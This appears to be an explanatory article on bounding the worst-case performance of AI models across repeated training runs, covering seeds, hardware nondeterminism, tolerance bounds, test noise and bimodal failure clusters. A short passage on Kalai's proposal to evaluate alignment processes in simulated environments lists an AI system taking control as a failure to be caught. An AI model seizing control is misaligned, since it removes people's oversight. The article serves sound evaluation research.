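# Bounding the worst-case performance of AI systems when training conditions vary

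## Training conditions, scores and lower bounds

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights from data. Many steps of training involve chance, so a developer who trains a system twice with the same code and data normally gets two different models, one of which performs somewhat worse than the other.

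Changes in training conditions often affect a model's score too little to matter, but not always. PolyPythia is a public collection of small language models for which researchers repeated each training run with different random seeds (a seed is the number that starts a random number generator). *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined three of the runs with 410 million weights and describes one of them as a run in which learning failed. Anyone planning to train such a system again therefore has reason to ask how bad the next model could be. A lower bound on a training process is a value that the next model's score will never, or only rarely, fall below, provided that training conditions vary only in stated ways.

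Training conditions are everything that can differ between two trainings of the same system. A training run is one complete training under one draw of those conditions, and it produces one model. The score is whatever number measures that model's performance, and higher is better unless noted.

### Where training runs diverge

Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's outputs for them (the forward pass), and measures the error with a loss function. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and shifts every weight slightly that way. It repeats these steps thousands or millions of times.

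A random number generator sets the network's initial weights and shuffles the order of the training examples. Many developers also use augmentation, which randomly changes the examples (by flipping or cropping a picture, for instance), and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A single seed often controls all of this randomness, so "varying the seed" can mean varying several things at once.

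Hardware adds differences that no seed controls. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Random draws can also differ, since an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. PyTorch, a widely used training library, therefore does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

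The settings, or hyperparameters, such as the size of each weight update, also vary. Developers choose them by hand or by an automatic search that adds its own randomness. The data varies too, because a training set is a sample, and records from another month or hospital would have made a different one.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of variance affect scores on five tasks. They varied one source at a time over 200 seeds and held the others fixed. Resampling the training data changed the score most. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Data order caused about as much as the initial weights, and so, on average, did the automatic search for settings. Varying only the seed may therefore leave out the largest source of variance.

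The variation from different sources of randomness in training does not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models of 300 million weights in each of three setups. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed independently, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found much the same with 100 runs per source. In their small image classifier, varying the initial weights, data order, augmentation or low-level arithmetic alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and varying all four together produced 0.26.

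They attribute this to training, which magnifies even the smallest disturbance. When they changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent and trained again, the two models differed by more than ten points of accuracy after three passes through the data. The gap had shrunk to about a tenth of a point by the end of training, but over many repetitions this change produced nearly as much final spread as all the other sources combined.

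Hardware arithmetic can affect scores much less than the seed does. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only the arithmetic of several processors working together could differ. The weights drifted apart by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the score was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied too. The studies compared here used different systems and scores, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the one-weight experiment and found that its result depends on how long training lasts. The choice of score can also matter a good deal. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, cite earlier work in which hardware and software factors alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on single classes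 by up to 52.4%.

Developers can remove some of this variation with enough effort. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware and get a bit-for-bit identical result. This helps with audits but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) eliminates the variation from initial weights, batch order and processor arithmetic. Variation from the composition of the data remained, and a rough estimate from three data splits put its standard deviation at 0.031 under the fixed batch order and 0.012 under ordinary shuffling.

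### The score as a random variable

Bouthillier and colleagues treat a measured score as one realisation of a random variable. Let C be the training conditions, drawn at random according to a stated rule. Training under C yields a model h(C), and measuring that model yields a score X = s(h(C)). The outcome distribution is the distribution of X, and F(x) is the probability that a run scores x or less.

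The definition of the outcome distribution includes the rule for drawing the training conditions C. The same code has different outcome distributions under "any seed, with this data set" and "any seed, with any month's data from last year", and a bound that holds for one may fail for the other. The declared set of conditions is the set, or the rule, that a bound covers.

### Three meanings of worst case

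Suppose a developer trains a classifier with ten seeds and gets accuracies of 91, 88, 90, 92, 84, 90, 91, 89, 91 and 90 percent. The worst case looks like 84 percent.

Suppose the declared set consists of 1,000 equally likely seeds, with everything else fixed, and that we know all 1,000 scores, which nobody would in practice. One hundred of the seeds score below 87, and the other 900 score 87 or more. Five of those hundred seeds produced runs that learned very little and scored 41, 43, 45, 47 and 49.

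The lowest score observed in ten runs is 84. Another ten runs would probably have given a different figure, and adding runs to the original ten can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The lower 10% quantile, the score below which a tenth of runs fall, is 87. It is a property of the training process and doesn't depend on how many runs the developer does, though the developer can only estimate it. The true minimum over the declared set is 41.

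In this batch, the lowest observed score is below the 10% quantile. About 35% of the time it would not be, because the chance that ten seeds all miss the bottom hundred is roughly 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times. Ten seeds miss all five of the failed runs about 95% of the time, and the developer could not infer the true minimum of 41 from the ten scores above. Training all 1,000 seeds would reveal it. When the declared set is unlimited, such as every data set that a hospital might collect, the developer cannot test every case, and guaranteeing a minimum requires a mathematical argument. The guaranteed minimum can also be too low to be useful. If some conceivable data set ruins the model, the true minimum is close to zero, however rarely anyone would encounter that data.

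### Coverage, confidence and conditional value at risk

Most statistical bounds concern the quantile. A typical one is that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs score above 80. The 90% is the coverage, a share of future training runs, and the 95% is the confidence, which describes the procedure that produced the number 80. If a hundred teams each trained a new batch of runs from the same process and computed a limit by the same method, about 95 or more of them would get a limit that lies below the scores of at least 90% of runs. The rest would set their limits too high and could not tell this from their own data.

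Statisticians call this a tolerance bound. MathWorld's *Tolerance Interval* defines the two-sided version; for a lower limit L alone, the condition becomes P[1 − F(L) ≥ 0.90] ≥ 0.95. The outer probability is over the sample of runs, since L changes from one sample to the next. ISO's standard *Statistical interpretation of data* gives procedures for one-sided limits of this kind, both for normally distributed scores and for scores assumed only to have a continuous distribution. In the invented example, a developer who always reported the lowest of ten scores as the 90% limit would have about 65% confidence, so reaching the usual 95% takes more runs or stronger assumptions.

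A tolerance bound is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for an average. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators with one recipe and scored them by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better). The 95% confidence interval for the mean was 34.74 ± 0.18. The individual models' scores, each averaged over ten evaluations, ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. Training more models would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width but would not reduce the spread among the models.

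Coverage leaves open what happens in the uncovered tenth. If at least 90% of runs score above 80, the others might score 79 or 5. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, takes account of this by averaging the worst share of outcomes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the α-quantile, so that α = 0.10 gives the average over the worst tenth of runs. In the example, the five failed seeds average 45. If the other 95 in the bottom hundred average 85, the conditional value at risk at 10% is 83. Had the five failures averaged 5, the quantile would still be 87 and the conditional value at risk would drop to 81. Even so, it is an average, and a very bad run can sit inside it without moving it far.

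### Training runs and inputs

A finished model does poorly on some inputs. Write r(h, z) for the result of model h on input z. The score s(h) is typically the average of r(h, z) over many inputs. A bound over training runs limits s(h) as the model changes from run to run, while a bound over inputs limits r(h, z) as the input changes and the model stays fixed. Neither bound implies the other. Suppose every run of a process for training a skin-lesion classifier produces a model with exactly 90% accuracy, and all of these models misread the same tenth of patients. The lower bound of 90% over runs is correct, even though every model fails for those patients. A developer can also measure one finished model's accuracy very precisely by testing it on a million pictures, but this doesn't show how accurate the model from next month's training will be.

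In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error how to act, Chan and colleagues calculate conditional value at risk separately across the final scores of different training runs and across repeated trials of a single trained system. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also measures reliability across training runs separately from risk after training.

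Published error bars often cover only the uncertainty in scoring one trained model and leave out the variation between training runs. Dufour and colleagues scored each of their 25 image generators on ten fresh sets of images. The standard deviation of the FID was 0.14 between sets of images from the same model and 0.44 between training runs. Using ten times as many images would cut the first figure to about a third but would not change the second. For a language model tested on 1,000 questions, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an error of ±3.4 percentage points from the choice of questions and roughly twice as much variation between training runs.

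A limited test set can make models look more different than they are. Jordan trained a standard image classifier 60,000 times and split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy over the whole population of pictures was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores. The finding does not extend to unstable training or to test data unlike the training data, where the models did differ in quality. A lower bound on the test score therefore applies only to that test, and a low-scoring run may not be worse in use.

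### Who needs such a bound

Some organisations retrain routinely, because new data has arrived or because the data encountered in use has drifted from the training data. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a medical device manufacturer can request authorisation for planned changes, including retraining, before making them. The plan should name the triggers for retraining and set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a retrained version fails the criteria and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer can use a bound on the training process to estimate how often retraining will fail, and so how often it may have to keep an ageing model in service. For properties that the acceptance criteria do not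 measure, the manufacturer has to rely mainly on what it knows about the behaviour of the training process.

The agency, by contrast, authorises a procedure before its future models exist, and it does not intend to re-review each change that follows the plan. Test results from the current model cannot establish how later models will perform, so the agency needs evidence about the range of models that the procedure produces.

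Some evaluators have only one model but know that its training process varies. This is common where training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most of its configurations. For one model of three billion weights it used three seeds, and the average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. It would be unsafe to assume that other systems vary as little. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion weights with eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. Variation also depends on the ability being tested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initial weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but either could change accuracy on unfamiliar kinds by more than 90%. Testing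 a model directly is preferable wherever possible, because its own results are better evidence about it than results from other runs. The bound on the training process is useful for abilities that have not been tested in this model but have been measured across other runs.

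## Choosing which conditions to vary and which score to bound

A developer who wants a lower bound must choose which training conditions to vary between runs and which score to bound. Both choices change the outcome distribution, so better statistics cannot correct a poor choice afterwards.

### What each choice of conditions covers

The easiest choice is to vary only the seed. The bound covers retraining with the same code, data and settings, but not new data, new settings or any randomness the seed doesn't control. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reports results over three seeds, but its seed controlled only the initial weights and dropout. A separate generator shuffled the data, and all three runs saw the examples in the same order.

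Varying only one source of randomness can understate the total variation, and by how much depends partly on the length of training. Jordan gave a small image classifier separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and trained it 4,000 times in each arrangement. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when everything did. After four passes, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. In the image generator that Dufour and colleagues studied, no single source reproduced the full standard deviation of 0.438. Varying only the random noise used at each training step gave 0.336, varying only the initial weights gave 0.294, and varying only the data order gave 0.221. Reseeding everything is therefore safer than varying one source alone.

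Developers build many systems in stages, and reseeding only the last stage can miss most of the variation. In the speech system of *GSLM2* (2026), an encoder first learns to represent recorded speech, and a language model then learns from the encoder's output. The encoder's seed accounted for more variance than the language model's seed on every measure reported, assuming the two effects add. A bound computed by reseeding only the fine-tuning therefore covers another fine-tuning of the same base model, but it may fail when the base model changes.

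A developer who expects to retune the system should also vary the settings and specify the method, such as repeating an automatic search or drawing values from a stated range. Settings can change the spread of scores as well as their average, so a bound obtained at one setting is weak evidence about performance at another. Jordan trained 1,000 models at each of several learning rates, which scale the size of each weight update. Doubling the best rate raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimated that the variance in the models' real accuracy rose fivefold.

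Varying the composition of the data extends the bound to other samples from the same source. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained language models on different random selections from one collection of web text. With 1.34 billion weights, the standard deviation was 0.26 points between selections and 0.41 between training seeds. With 3.33 billion weights, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09. These are rough estimates because each comes from three seeds, but they give no reason to think that one kind of variation can replace the other. Resampling also doesn't cover a change in the source, such as a different mix of patients next year.

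All these bounds also assume that the conditions are chosen at random. In an early large study of seeds, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier with 10,000 of them. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, a minimum of 89.01% and a maximum of 90.83%. A random draw from these seeds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the lowest score, but an adversary who can choose the seed can produce it every time. Coverage of random draws gives no protection against such an adversary, so the developer needs the minimum over the declared set, which requires a search or a proof. Picard was more worried about the opposite case, in which researchers adjust and retrain a system until it scores well and so unintentionally select a lucky seed.

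### Separating real differences from test noise

A system may score low on one test by chance and perform no worse in use, so a developer needs to know how much of the spread in scores between training runs comes from the test itself.

If a model classifies 90% of all relevant pictures correctly and is tested on 10,000 pictures drawn at random, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the measured accuracy is therefore √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. If a training process always produced models with exactly this accuracy and the developer tested each on 10,000 new random pictures, about one model in twenty would score below 89.5% by chance.

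Developers normally use the same test for every model, and that changes the calculation. A picture now adds to the spread only if some runs get it right and others get it wrong. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify picture i. If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

With 10,000 pictures and an average accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs depends on how the errors are distributed. If each run has an independent 10% chance of getting each picture wrong, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. If all runs fail on the same 1,000 pictures, it is zero. If all runs get the same 8,000 pictures right and have an independent 50% chance on each of the other 2,000, it is 0.22 points.

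In the coin-toss case, the test score can be off by a further 0.20 points (0.22² + 0.20² = 0.30²), because the test may happen to contain too many or too few hard pictures. This error moves every model's score in the same direction, so retraining can't reveal it. Only a larger test reduces it.

Jordan used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 test pictures. Jordan did 60,000 training runs at each of four lengths, which were 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

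To check whether lucky runs would also do well on new pictures, Jordan split the test pictures into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. After short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes through the training data, this correlation had almost disappeared, and the run that scored highest on the first half, out of 60,000, did no better than average on the second.

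Errors on different pictures also looked nearly independent. For one pair of test pictures, 36.2% of the runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. The formula above predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the whole test, and the observed value was 0.149. The plain binomial formula treats all pictures as equally hard and overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

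The small excess over independence is what reveals real differences between models. Jordan proves that the following quantity is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy over the whole population of pictures:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)].

With the rounded figures, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, and its square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded data give 0.033. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test and an estimated 0.034 in the population. But after only four passes on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.56 and 0.52, so nearly all of the spread in test scores came from real differences between the classifiers.

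Real differences also appeared in the two exceptions already noted, with unstable training and with unfamiliar test data. BERT-large, a language model, was unstable when Jordan fine-tuned it on a small set of sentence pairs. Across 1,000 runs, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 in the population, compared with 0.80 and 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. On sketches, the ImageNet classifiers differed in real accuracy by 0.257 points, more than seven times as much as on ordinary photographs.

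Few developers can repeat the subtraction at Jordan's precision. The two variances on CIFAR-10 differ by about 5%, while a variance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 47% if the scores are roughly normal. Reducing that error to 2% takes about 5,000 runs. In the 2024 version of the paper, Jordan developed a shortcut for problems with two classes. The variance due to the test is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items, so one run is enough to estimate it. With 10% errors on 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. The shortcut assumes calibration across runs, meaning that among the pictures that 30% of runs label as cats, about 30% really are cats. If the scores from a few runs spread much more widely than that standard deviation, the models probably differ in underlying accuracy.

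Systems that act or write at random add another layer of noise, since the same model can give a different result on the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise that comes from having a limited set of questions. Repeating the questions reduces only the prediction noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which tests agents on maps of small grid worlds, gives a formula for the variance between training seeds when every agent faces the same maps:

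V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / m + σ²_noise / (m r),

where m is the number of maps and r the number of attempts at each. The middle term reflects the fact that different seeds find different maps hard, much as Jordan's runs failed on different pictures. Suppose the three standard deviations are 1, 5 and 10 points. One attempt at each of 25 maps gives V = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and four attempts at each of 100 maps give V = 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. More testing can never bring V below 1, the part that belongs to the models.

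Removing test noise gives a better estimate of the variance, but a lower quantile also depends on the shape of the distribution. A simple check is to retest the lowest-scoring models on new items. If their scores rise to the average, test noise probably caused the low scores.

### Scores that vary more than accuracy

The same set of models can vary little on one score and widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek using three different seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of questions. The weakest model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting failures probably explain part of its low score. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so a bound on the language of the reasoning could be much tighter than a bound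 on accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* also found one benchmark that stayed relatively stable between seeds, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short texts.

The meaning of a bound also depends on how the score is computed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages results over the last several saved versions of each model before comparing seeds. This smooths out fluctuations late in training, but a bound on the smoothed score does not cover the single version a developer releases.

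Le and Cao (2026) found a much larger contrast in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness, which averaged 54.3%.

Certified robustness is the share of test pictures for which a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, can show that no small change to the picture alters the network's answer. For a picture x and a network f, it has to prove that

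f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with max_j |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε,

where j runs over the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The figures above are for ε = 0.007. Le and Cao tried 100 pictures per model and allowed five minutes for each proof. A picture counts against the model if time runs out, even when no harmful change exists, so a low score can mean that the network is hard to verify.

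Test noise cannot explain the MNIST result. With 100 pictures and a mean near 54%, the binomial standard error is about 5 points, but the best of the ten models scored 83 points above the worst. Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's split test with 50 pictures in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.986 at ε = 0.007, so seeds that scored well on one half also tended to score well on the other.

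They then trained ten models to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Accuracy varied by 0.198 points and certified robustness by 4.9 to 11.8, depending on ε. The results table gives split-half correlations from 0.311 to 0.834 for these models, and from 0.966 to 0.989 for MNIST. (The paper's discussion of earlier work has 0.963 and 0.455 instead. The first is not in the table, and the second is the table's value for one intermediate ε.)

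Le and Cao take the weak correlations as a sign that certified robustness may not carry over to new data, but the small test could explain much of the weakness. For most values of ε, the spread between the Mars models is only slightly larger than the 4 to 5 points that binomial noise could produce. At ε = 0.0009, where the spread is 11.8 points, subtracting this noise implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the halves, close to the 0.733 in the table.

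Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 11.8 would run from about 8 to 22. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached a preset level, 99.4% for MNIST. This rule makes the accuracies more similar, so the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 probably exaggerates how steady accuracy would be under ordinary training. The MNIST spread is still far too large to ignore, and accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

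They advise against keeping only the most robust seed, which they regard as tuning the system to the test. But a proof about a finished model remains valid however the developer chose that model, and on MNIST the selected seed's advantage extended to other pictures. Selection does not, however, improve the next single run. If the developer always trains ten models and keeps the best, the bound should treat all ten together as one run of the process.

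### Varying the whole environment

The widest choice is to vary everything around the training process. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Adam Kalai proposed doing this for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Kalai would evaluate the code that trains and aligns a model, rather than any one model it produces.

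Evaluators would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a program that checks whether the outcome counts as a failure. A failure could be an unfair decision or an AI system taking control. In each environment, the evaluators would run the whole training process from the start, deploy the resulting model and let events play out, including disasters that nobody could risk in reality.

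The guarantee comes from drawing the environments independently from one distribution. If the process fails in a share p of all environments, the chance of seeing no failure in N draws is (1 − p)^N. For p = 5% and N = 59, this is just under 5%. After 59 environments without a failure, the evaluators can state with 95% confidence that the process fails in fewer than 5% of environments from this distribution. They don't need to know how the process works, but they need to run the full training 59 times. Kalai acknowledged the expense and had no paper on the proposal at the time of the talk.

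However, the real world is not drawn from the evaluators' distribution. Kalai also noted that the real world has to be a plausible sample from the simulations. If every simulator leaves out the same feature of reality, adding more environments will not expose a failure that depends on it. Similarly, engineers often train robots in simulators whose conditions vary at random, but *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee safety in actual use. Its method adds a test of each trained controller, using data from the real system, before the controller acts.

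Kalai answers that a broad range of simulations should catch more problems than a single simulation that may be wrong, just as trying a treatment on many people, or even on animals, tells us something about a person outside the trial. That is a good reason to use the method to find failures, but it doesn't justify reading the 5% as the probability of failure in the real world.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply similar reasoning to one finished model. They draw requirements at random, each with its own test data and an acceptable level of loss, and ask how far success on the training requirements extends to new ones. They measure the average squared excess over the acceptable loss. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements, with ten examples for each, to estimate the gap between the training requirements and the whole population to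 within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is feasible because a new requirement requires a few test questions, whereas each of Kalai's environments requires a training run. The guarantee has the same limit, and they leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

### A template for a complete claim

A lower bound is complete when a reader could, in principle, repeat the procedure and check it. The following wording is enough:

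> When training runs differ only in [conditions], drawn by [sampling rule], at least [coverage] of future runs will have a [score] of at least [threshold]. The procedure used to compute this bound has a confidence level of [confidence].

The table shows it filled in for the earlier ten-seed classifier, assuming a test of 10,000 pictures, and for a process that passed in 59 simulated environments.

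| Part of the claim | Ten-seed classifier | Simulated environments |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Initial weights, data order and augmentation | Training data, simulated actors and events |
| Sampling rule | Seeds drawn at random before training | Independent draws from a named generator of environments |
| Score | Accuracy on a fixed set of 10,000 pictures | 1 for no failure, 0 for failure |
| Threshold | 84% | 1 |
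| Coverage | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence | About 65% | 95% |

The sampling rule should also specify how to handle runs that crash or go visibly wrong. If the developer restarts them, the bound applies only to training with restarts, and anyone who later trains the system without restarting failed runs may get a model that scores below the bound. Omitting such runs without disclosing it removes the low scores that a lower bound is meant to describe.

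## What the scores of repeated training runs look like

Once a developer has chosen the conditions and the score, each training run produces one score. How low the next score could be depends on the shape of the distribution the scores come from. The most familiar shape is the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve in which scores quickly become rarer further below the mean. About one run in 44 scores more than two standard deviations below the mean, and about one in 740 scores more than three below.

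Real scores can depart from this curve. The distribution may be skewed, with a longer tail on one side. It may contain an outlier, which is a single score far from the rest. It may also contain a failure cluster, which is a group of runs with similar scores well below the others, so that a plot of the scores has two peaks with a gap between them.

### How often scores follow a normal curve

Coakley and Gundersen compared distributions across many systems. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs, varying only the seed within each experiment. Some experiments trained image classifiers, and the others trained forecasting models, which predict quantities such as road traffic or the temperature of electrical transformers from past values. They tested 122 outcome distributions (28 from image classification and 94 from forecasting) for normality.

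They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which sorts the scores and compares them with the values that a sorted normal sample of the same size has on average. It calculates

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²,

where x_(i) is the i-th lowest score, x̄ is the mean, and the constants a_i come from the normal curve. W is close to 1 when the scores fit the curve and falls as they depart from it. The p-value is the probability that a truly normal process would give a W at least this low.

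With 100 runs, the test can detect departures too small to matter, so Coakley and Gundersen also graded their size, treating a W between 0.95 and 0.98 as a mild departure and a W below 0.95 as a substantial one. Of the 122 distributions, 71 departed from the normal curve at the 5% level, 32 mildly and 39 substantially. Forecasting accounted for 37 of the 39 substantial departures.

They then tested whether non-normal distributions made up more than half of the total. The p-value was 0.042 for all 122 distributions, 0.009 for forecasting and 0.828 for image classification. Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. This raised the forecasting p-value to 0.027 and the overall p-value to 0.084. At the usual limit of 0.05, the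 finding that most distributions are non-normal remains significant only for forecasting.

This doesn't make the image classifiers' scores normal, because one half is a high threshold. Twelve of the 28 distributions failed the Shapiro–Wilk test, and only one or two would have failed by chance if all of them had been normal. But ten of the 12 departures were mild, so a normal curve may still describe the middle of those distributions quite well.

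Turan, Loog and Tax (2026), in *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, found departures even more often among older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression. They drew 1,000 training sets of each size from ten datasets, and about 94% of the resulting distributions failed the test. That figure is not comparable with 71 out of 122, because 1,000 repetitions reveal smaller departures than 100 do, and because they resampled the data rather than only changing the seed. In one of their examples, tuning the settings raised a classifier's average accuracy but created a second peak close to its untuned score, so a group of runs gained almost nothing.

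### Outliers, model size and average performance

Coakley and Gundersen counted unusually bad runs using statistician John Tukey's outlier rule. Let Q1 be the score that cuts off the lowest quarter of runs and Q3 the score that cuts off the highest quarter. A run is a low outlier if it scores below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1), and a high outlier if it scores above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). They scored forecasting models by average error, so for those models the high outliers are the bad runs.

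If scores were normally distributed, 0.35% of runs would lie beyond each limit. The image classifiers with random initial weights averaged 1.0 bad outlier per 100 runs, about three times that rate, and the forecasting models averaged 2.83, about eight times that rate. The forecasting models averaged 0.36 good outliers per 100 runs, about what a normal distribution would give, so almost all of their excess outliers were bad.

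The rule measures distance relative to the spread of the middle half of the runs, so when most runs score almost the same, one that is only slightly worse counts as an outlier. NLinear, the smallest forecasting model, had a good average and a narrow spread, but it produced bad outliers more often than any other model.

Model size had no consistent effect. In 138 comparisons between forecasting models of different sizes, the smaller model had the lower standard deviation 111 times. But the larger model had fewer bad outliers in 78 comparisons and more in 47. Much of this difference came from the smallest and largest models, NLinear and the large Autoformer, while the two models of intermediate size were nearly even. Among image classifiers, no effect of size remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a larger version of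 a system will train more reliably.

Average performance did not reliably predict how much a model's runs varied either. Forecasting models with lower average error tended to have a smaller gap between their best and worst runs, but the correlation was only 0.42. For image classifiers, the relationship was not significant after correction.

Longer training can narrow or widen the gap between a model's best and worst runs. For ResNet20, a small image classifier, the gap in accuracy fell from 11.04 percentage points after 10 passes through the data to 1.18 points after 200. For Autoformer, a forecasting model, the gap tripled between one pass and ten, and the average error rose from 0.459 to 0.511. For all four forecasting models, the number of passes that gave the lowest average error also gave the smallest gap, or nearly the smallest. Stopping at the right time may therefore improve both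 the average and the worst runs.

### Runs that split into two groups

In some systems the bad runs form a group of their own, though outlier counts treat them as stray points. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) gave an early report of this in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model that Jordan later found to be unstable, 2,100 times across four tasks. They varied only the data order and the initial weights of the last layer, which has about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights.

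On the three tasks with fewer than 9,000 training examples, some runs diverged and did little better than a program that always gives the most common answer. On two of these tasks, the scores formed two clear peaks, with standard deviations of 6.1 and 6.9 points. On the fourth task, which had 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points.

For each small task, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 seeds for the initial weights with 25 seeds for the data order, giving 625 runs. Runs with the worst seeds were more likely to diverge than to learn anything useful. Runs that share a seed are therefore not independent, so the 625 runs give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than 625 independent runs would.

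Such failures still occur. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to choose the right software function for a request. They used several forms of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. One form gave accuracies of 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0% over five seeds. Another gave one run at 52.3% and four between 77 and 86%. With a third form, one of three runs scored 0.9% and the other two averaged about 85%, so the mean of 57.1% is not close to any run's score.

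A run counts as collapsed if it scores below 55%. Such a cutoff can be arbitrary, since the run at 62.2% is about 20 points below ordinary training and 14 points above the nearest collapsed run. The models also failed in different ways. Some named a valid but wrong function, while the model that scored 0.9% wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before naming any function.

Three or five runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution of scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add and count. They used 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on problems of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit problems.

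Every run of the smallest addition models failed on the longer problems. Once the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer (explained in the next part), the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly. A researcher who trains one model of each size can therefore see what looks like an abrupt gain in ability when only the probability of a successful run has changed.

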